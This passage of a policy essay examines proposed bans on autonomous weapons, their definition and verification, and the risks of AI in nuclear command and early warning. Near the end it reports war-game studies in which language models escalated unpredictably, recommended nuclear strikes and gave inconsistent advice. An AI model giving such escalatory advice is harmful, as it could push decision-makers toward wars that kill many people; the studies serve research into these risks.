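- **Talks with Russia and China** would cover how AI might turn a crisis into a war. They could lead to an agreement on "autonomous incidents", modelled on the 1972 agreement that set rules for American and Soviet ships meeting at sea. The countries could also build in "automated escalation tripwires", which would prevent a system from escalating in certain situations unless a person intervened.
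- **Standards shared with allies** would say how to develop, test and use these weapons.
- **Research on verification** would look for ways to show that a weapon works as intended without revealing its secrets.
- **Protection against theft and misuse** would include features that stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming a weapon. The United States might share these even with rivals, as it shared locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

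The commissioners also wanted governments to promise that only humans would authorise nuclear strikes. They were open to a later agreement on specific types of weapon, provided countries could verify it. That is closer to Russell's request than anything in Work's 2019 speech, though the commissioners did not propose any text either.

### Which weapons would a ban cover?

In 2019 Work described a weapon that nobody had built. Less than two years later, in his paper for CNAS, he listed weapons the United States had fielded that meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system. One was the TASM, which flew unsupervised once it was beyond the horizon.

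Work can reconcile the two statements. A commander decided to launch the TASM at an expected ship within a set area, so the missile was not "independent from human direction". But almost any weapon is under human direction in that sense, including a swarm that someone releases over a city with orders to kill every adult man. If an autonomous weapon is instead one that nobody supervises after launch, the United States had one some 40 years ago. Work's claim that autonomous weapons don't exist therefore depends on a definition so narrow that it excludes most of what worries Russell.

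The campaign's language is also ambiguous. Human Rights Watch (2018) asked governments to negotiate a protocol "preemptively banning fully autonomous weapons" by the end of 2019. "Fully" suggests that no human is involved at all, which is how Work took it. Wareham's standard, meaningful human control over the use of force, could cover many more weapons, arguably including a TASM. So Work dismissed the ban's target as science fiction while also complaining, with some reason, that the wording might cover real weapons.

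This confusion continued after the exchange. In October 2026, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon advisers on the subject, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that people use "autonomous weapons" for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a Terminator. They argue that autonomy is a matter of degree, and that the useful question is how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and attacking targets. They also distinguish weapons from decision-support systems.

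Others want to erase that line. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The paper is about bringing such software into military use and does not call for a ban. But if negotiators adopted that definition and then banned what it covers, some of the targeting tools Work wanted to protect could become illegal, so his worry in 2019 had some basis.

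The Red Cross's approach avoids part of the problem because it is based on what the weapon attacks. A ban on autonomous weapons that attack people is easier to define than a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", and it would not affect missile defence. It would still have a military drawback, because infantry are a major target for drones in Ukraine, and an army short of soldiers may badly want drones that can find enemy infantry without an operator.

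### Could anyone check?

Verifying a ban is hard even with a good definition. Just Security points out that some weapons could already operate fully autonomously, and are semi-autonomous only because policy requires a person to select the target. An inspector could examine such a weapon without learning how its owner would use it in a war. A software update could also quickly make a legal weapon illegal.

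This is a strong objection to a ban on owning these weapons, but a rule about using them is easier to check. Investigators could examine an attack afterwards, as they do with other suspected war crimes, and ask who launched the weapon, where, for how long and against what. The commissioners themselves suggested that weapons could keep "authenticatable records of operation", logs that others can confirm are genuine, and that international inspectors could spot-check them if they suspected a violation.

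Such logs would have gaps. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own log unless it has already transmitted it, and a country that means to cheat can switch the recorder off. Still, the logs may soon exist for other reasons. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require the American military to keep records of the data and logic its autonomous weapons use to select targets. It was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the bill, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

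The commissioners also applied their verification standard unevenly. They rejected a ban partly because nobody could verify it, yet they recommended a nuclear pledge that they admitted "would not be verifiable", saying it "could still be stabilizing". This difference is defensible if the reason is that the pledge matched existing American policy and required the military to give up nothing, while a ban would take away weapons it wants. But in that case the objection to a ban is mainly the loss of those weapons, and verification matters less than the chapter implies.

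The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons offers some evidence for both sides. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, which is the outcome the commissioners feared. Most other countries seem to have kept to the treaty, but biological weapons, unlike drones, were never very useful on the battlefield.

The commissioners had some evidence that Russian and Chinese promises would be empty. Russia had used poorly performing robotic ground vehicles in Syria, and China was exporting armed drones, including one that its maker advertised as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. According to Breaking Defense, China in 2019 supported a ban on using autonomous weapons but reserved the right to develop and build them. Russia has since fielded the V2U drone, which reportedly needs no operator. But Russia has also spent years resisting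 binding rules. A government that planned to sign a treaty and ignore it would have less reason to resist, so Russia probably expects that a treaty would harm it in some way, if only by damaging its reputation.

A ban may be hardest to verify for small killer drones, the weapons Russell cares about most. The commissioners warned that makeshift weapons built from commercial parts would be especially difficult to regulate. A treaty could discourage governments from ordering small killer drones by the million and make them harder to buy, but it could not stop a terrorist group from adding software to a few dozen hobby drones.

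### Would Western armies hold back?

Work said there was no evidence that a Western army would use an unsupervised weapon, a claim that was reasonable in 2019. That year a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review under Directive 3000.09. Either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous enough to need it, or officials had waived the review.

The Pentagon's reviews of lethal autonomous weapons have since become harder for outsiders to follow. In 2023 reporters spent months asking how the Pentagon was running them and learned little, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress now requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of these weapons through 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, so lawmakers may know more than the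 public does.

Replicator was the first big test of Work's claim. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, who then held Work's old post, announced that the Pentagon would field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years, mostly to counter China's larger numbers. The Pentagon reportedly had hundreds by the deadline. The first weapon it named was the Switchblade 600, a flying munition whose operator picks the target on a screen and can call off the attack. The Switchblade is therefore semi-autonomous, so Replicator does not contradict Work's claim. It does show how soon the Pentagon began to seek the large numbers of cheap drones that Russell had warned about.

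The events of 2026 are more awkward for him. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of it. The AI company Anthropic then refused contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it. Horowitz and Kahn think the dispute arose partly because the two sides used different definitions, and they doubt that large language models would add much to fully autonomous weapons at present. The dispute is therefore evidence that the Pentagon did not want a supplier to rule out an unsupervised weapon, but not that it was about to use one.

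Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo set deadlines of January 7 for the Pentagon to choose a nominee for commander and October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the authority he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

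The name does not establish that the drones will choose their own targets, because a person can still choose every target for an unmanned drone. The mission statement Vincent quotes refers to "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", but does not specify who selects targets. However, a headquarters with tens of thousands of drones will not have a spare operator for each one, and an enemy that jams radio links can cut off the operators it does have. Both problems are reasons to use drones that can finish an attack alone, which Work's principles would allow.

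The Senate committee seems unwilling to rely on military restraint alone. Its draft would require that people be able to supervise and stop these weapons, and would create a database of failures and near misses. Work's sixth principle, by contrast, makes supervision after launch optional. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it is hardly opposed to autonomous weapons. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon.

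On the evidence so far, Work's prediction has not failed, but he based it on law, policy and tradition, and the policy is now being rewritten.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty that 128 countries have ratified. In August 2019 Jordan became the 26th country to endorse a total ban, and by then 90 had called for negotiations towards some kind of ban. The United States instead proposed a "non-binding code of conduct" in 2021, as Russell recounts. By November 2026 around 100 countries supported legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Support seems to have been broad by 2019 and to have grown slowly since, though the counts of 90 and 100 measure slightly different things.

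At the Geneva conference that month, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. The conference instead agreed on November 21 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Experts will draft rules over the next two years, but governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. Activists accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to ABC News.

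Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. The campaign called it a "watered-down mandate". The experts recently agreed on how to characterise these weapons, which gives them something to work from, but they still have no definition.

The convention works by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028 as well. Supporters could then write their own treaty outside the convention, as opponents of landmines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and five countries on or near Russia's border, including Finland and Poland, have withdrawn from it since Russia invaded Ukraine. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would cause the split among allies that the Commission warned about. Belgium, a NATO member, is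 one of the seven countries behind the proposal in Geneva.

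## Why Work fears AI in nuclear command more than autonomous weapons

In his August 2019 speech attacking the campaign for a ban, Work described two uses of AI that worried him more than any autonomous weapon. In the first, a country gives its nuclear command and control "an AI predictive system" that would "launch on certain parameters". In the second, software in a Chinese command centre in the Western Pacific reports that "everything looks like the Americans are going to attack" and advises a pre-emptive strike. Breaking Defense reported that he called the first "much, much, much more alarming" than any individual weapon.

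Work was comparing how bad the outcomes would be, and he is surely right about that. An autonomous weapon that hits the wrong target can do only as much damage as its explosives, while a mistaken nuclear launch could bring a nuclear reply. Work did not estimate how likely either scenario was. He also did not say that the Chinese strike would be nuclear, but a conventional attack on American forces could start a war that later became nuclear.

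### Three ways an error could start a war

Automatic launch is the simplest case. Designers choose the conditions in advance, and the system sends the order when its sensors indicate that they have been met. If a faulty sensor or an unforeseen event triggers the order, the missiles leave before anyone can notice the mistake.

An early-warning system combines data from satellites and radars and reports whether an attack is under way, but it does not launch weapons. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a working American command computer, which then showed an attack. Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the tape as a real attack, because a realistic tape contains everything the sensors would report in one. Someone had to look beyond the data to see that the warning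 was false.

Probably during the same incident, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 200 Soviet missiles. Hirsh (2025) quotes Brzezinski's account in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. Brzezinski had two more minutes to verify the report, then four to wake the president, get a decision and start the response. With a minute left, the aide called back to say it was a false alarm. If a trusted AI had confirmed the attack instead, Carter himself might have had to choose, because of a training tape, between ordering an immediate launch and risking the loss of American missiles in their silos.

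A decision-support system also recommends what to do, as in Work's second scenario. Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, the United States moves ships and bombers closer to deter China. Chinese software matches the movements to preparations for war and recommends striking first. The officers have little time, and people under pressure tend to trust a computer over their own doubts, which researchers call automation bias. They approve the strike, and the United States strikes back. An early-warning report claims that missiles are already in the air, which officers can at least try to check. They can't check a forecast of American intentions in time, and once China has struck, the war that follows makes the forecast look correct.

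In the last two cases a person gives the order, so a rule requiring a human in the loop would not prevent the war. Lin describes a chain of command with no people in it until the machine gives the national leader a "high-confidence recommendation". This arrangement satisfies the rule, but the leader has no other information to judge the recommendation by.

Leaders may not know that AI was involved. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and that many conventional sensors and intelligence networks feed into the wider enterprise. An error by an image-recognition model or a chatbot could pass through several of these before reaching someone who advises the president. Shanahan, a retired general who ran Project Maven in its early years, wants officials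 to disclose any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options.

Work relied on human review when he defended Maven, but in his second scenario people see the software's output and approve it, and the result is a catastrophe. He could fairly answer that picking out trucks in drone video is a much smaller judgment than predicting a war, and that analysts usually have more time to make it.

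Work wants AI throughout the conventional network to speed up the kill chain, but that is harder to separate from the AI he fears in nuclear command. According to Hirsh, Pentagon budget documents say that the network and nuclear command "must be developed in synchronization". Lin gives an example in which nuclear command contains no AI, but an AI authorized to attack satellites destroys some that guide conventional weapons. The country that owns them also relies on them for its nuclear forces, and fears that a nuclear attack is next. AI could be dangerous even if it made no mistakes. If it let one side reliably find the other's missile submarines, both would have more reason to strike first in a crisis.

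### What the Commission recommended

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the same chapter that rejected a ban, the Commission asked the US government to state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to repeat this in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy. Existing policy already required the president's explicit authorisation. The United States would then "actively press" Russia, China and other nuclear powers for similar statements. If neither Russia nor China agreed, the commissioners wanted an international pressure campaign to condemn them.

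This collective recommendation deals with Work's first scenario but does little about his second, in which the Chinese officers would be keeping the pledge because a human authorises the strike. The commissioners proposed talks on how AI affects crises, but they also said in a note that AI "should assist" with early warning, including by combining several sensors to confirm what one has detected and "potentially eliminate false detections". That could help when a single sensor fails, but it would probably have made things worse in 1979, when the false data all came from one tape.

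### Perimeter and the "dead hand"

The commissioners doubted that Russia shared American concerns, partly because of Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War to retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. According to Breaking Defense, Perimeter would detect the seismic shocks of nuclear explosions, try to reach the leadership and, if nobody answered, order the missiles to launch. The reporter, not Work, compared it with the first scenario. In 2025, Work told Hirsh that he believed Perimeter was "operational."

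Work is right to say "I believe", because the public evidence is limited. The commissioners could cite only "public reports" that Russia had once installed such a system. It is also unclear how automatic Perimeter is, since in some accounts of the Soviet design a few officers in a bunker make the final decision. A system of that age probably followed fixed rules and used nothing people would now call AI, though Russia may have modernised it.

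Perimeter also differs from the system Work imagined, which would predict an attack. Perimeter responds only after it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with leaders, so a false warning like the one in 1979 should not trigger it. Perimeter may even make leaders more patient, because they have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning if they are sure that retaliation will follow their deaths.

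Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffen, two American defence specialists, have argued that the United States may need a "dead hand" of its own because they think warning times are becoming too short for people to respond. Lowther told Hirsh that China is developing weapons that travel partly in orbit and could arrive from any direction, and that Russia will soon deploy hundreds of hypersonic gliders that are very hard to track. He also said that no president since Reagan has taken part in a nuclear war game, and that the five minutes after a warning are a terrible time to learn. He wants presidents to work through scenarios in advance and choose a response to each. If the system lost contact with the president, it would carry out the chosen response automatically.

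The proposal is more careful than its name suggests, because a president would make the decisions calmly and with advice. It would also prevent an enemy from escaping retaliation by killing the president. But the automatic part would not help a president who is alive, has five minutes to decide and doubts the warning. The proposal's rehearsals would help with that, and they don't require automatic launch. A cyberattack or broken communications could also make a living president appear dead. The United States already has missile submarines that should survive a surprise attack, although someone with the authority to order retaliation would have to survive too.

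Christian Brose, head of strategy at Anduril, a weapons company that sells military AI, told Hirsh he wants AI "nowhere near nuclear command and control". Shanahan and Lin are less strict. Shanahan accepts AI for designing warheads and keeping weapons secure, and sees possible benefits in early warning. Lin suggests that AI could predict when missile parts will fail or plan a cruise missile's route before a war. He considers a use less risky if people have time to review the result, can tell whether it is right and can isolate the system if it fails. The software in Work's Chinese command centre would do badly on at least the first two criteria.

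### What the war games show

Researchers have used simulated crises to see what language models would recommend. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study in which eight imaginary nations played for 14 turns, each representing a day. In each game, one model controlled all eight nations and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis.

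All five models showed sudden escalation that was hard to predict, and most escalated even when the game began peacefully. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the researchers, told Hirsh, referring to a Cold War general known for his enthusiasm for nuclear weapons.

Those models are now outdated, but *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) also found a great deal of escalation with newer ones. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area, and in 76% at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model ever gave in or withdrew.

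Deadlines changed the models' behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games against the other models and won none, but with a deadline it escalated and won 75%. Payne also built in accidents, which replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one without the opponent's knowledge. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had escalated a lesser move.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got a very different result. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked what a real country such as China should do. The models gave about 380,000 answers. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

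The gap between 95% and 2% is smaller than it looks, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of such games would include one. Payne's scenarios also encouraged escalation, because they had winners and losers and some included a message to a player that "this opportunity may not come again".

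The most useful finding for Work's second scenario may be that the models' advice was inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce very different advice.

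But Work's scenario starts with software mistaking ambiguous movements for signs of a coming attack, and these studies do not test that error because the researchers described the situation to the models. The games also left out the officers, so they cannot show how often people would follow bad advice. The multiple-choice format used by Jensen and colleagues did not let a model request more information, and a Chinese military system might not use a language model at all.

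A cautious adviser isn't necessarily safe either. In a 2023 war game at George Mason University, ChatGPT gave more restrained advice than the human team did. The people playing China took this as weakness and attacked Taiwan, according to Hirsh.

### Why seek a promise from governments you distrust?

The commissioners wanted governments to make a promise about nuclear launch, even though they expected the same governments' commitments on autonomous weapons to be "empty". Lin points out that a computer's owner could disguise the purpose of its code, so inspectors would struggle to check either promise.

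The commissioners argued that countries would have less incentive to build risky nuclear launch systems if they were confident that others were not building them. Game theorists call this an assurance game, though the commissioners called it "a classic prisoner's dilemma". Each side in an assurance game prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other, so a promise can help even without inspections. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, which makes a promise that nobody can check worthless. Autonomous weapons are closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because an army that secretly kept them could gain an advantage in battle.

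Shared interest therefore explains most of the difference. An accidental nuclear war could destroy the country that started it, and rulers have their own reasons to keep the launch decision to themselves. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that China's "Chairman Responsibility System" gives sole authority over nuclear launch to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party. But the commissioners admitted in a note that leaders who trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order might delegate it anyway, and that a political agreement probably would not stop them.

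The nuclear pledge is also easier to define, because people can agree on who authorised a launch more easily than on how much control over a drone is "meaningful". But that definition is easy because it covers only the last step, authorising the launch. Lin notes that it is unclear whether "the loop" in such pledges includes assessing early-warning data. A pledge that covered early warning and advice would raise the same questions about degrees of human control that have slowed the talks in Geneva.

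### Pledges, votes and talks

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States made the statement the Commission wanted, promising to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond launch, towards Work's second scenario. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which covers only the decision itself.

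According to Jensen and colleagues, every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has now said in some form that humans will remain in control. These statements are political, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow automatic launch but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

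American law places few limits on AI in nuclear command. A 2023 bill to require human oversight of nuclear launches did not pass. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated as policy, without imposing a ban, that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh in 2025 that Directive 3000.09 does not specifically apply to nuclear weapons and that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had "no standing guidance" on AI in nuclear command.

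Shanahan found no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. But he quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, telling senators that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. Faster analysis could give a president more time to think, but it could also lead everyone to expect a faster decision, which would make automation bias worse.

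The nuclear powers have resisted a broader rule at the United Nations. On December 1, 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding continued human control and oversight of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and all the other nuclear-weapon states either opposed it or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). Three of the governments that voted no had promised human control in 2022, so they may have objected to other parts of the text, such as its opening statement that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use.

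When President Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with a session due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's account of the meeting added that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the agreement includes no way to verify or enforce it and treats it as a way to reduce misunderstandings.

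Earlier that month, American and Chinese experts had warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A working channel would address Work's second scenario better than a pledge about launch would, because Chinese officers whose software predicted an American attack could ask Washington about it, though they would still have to believe the answer. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17, with the talks still due, that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.
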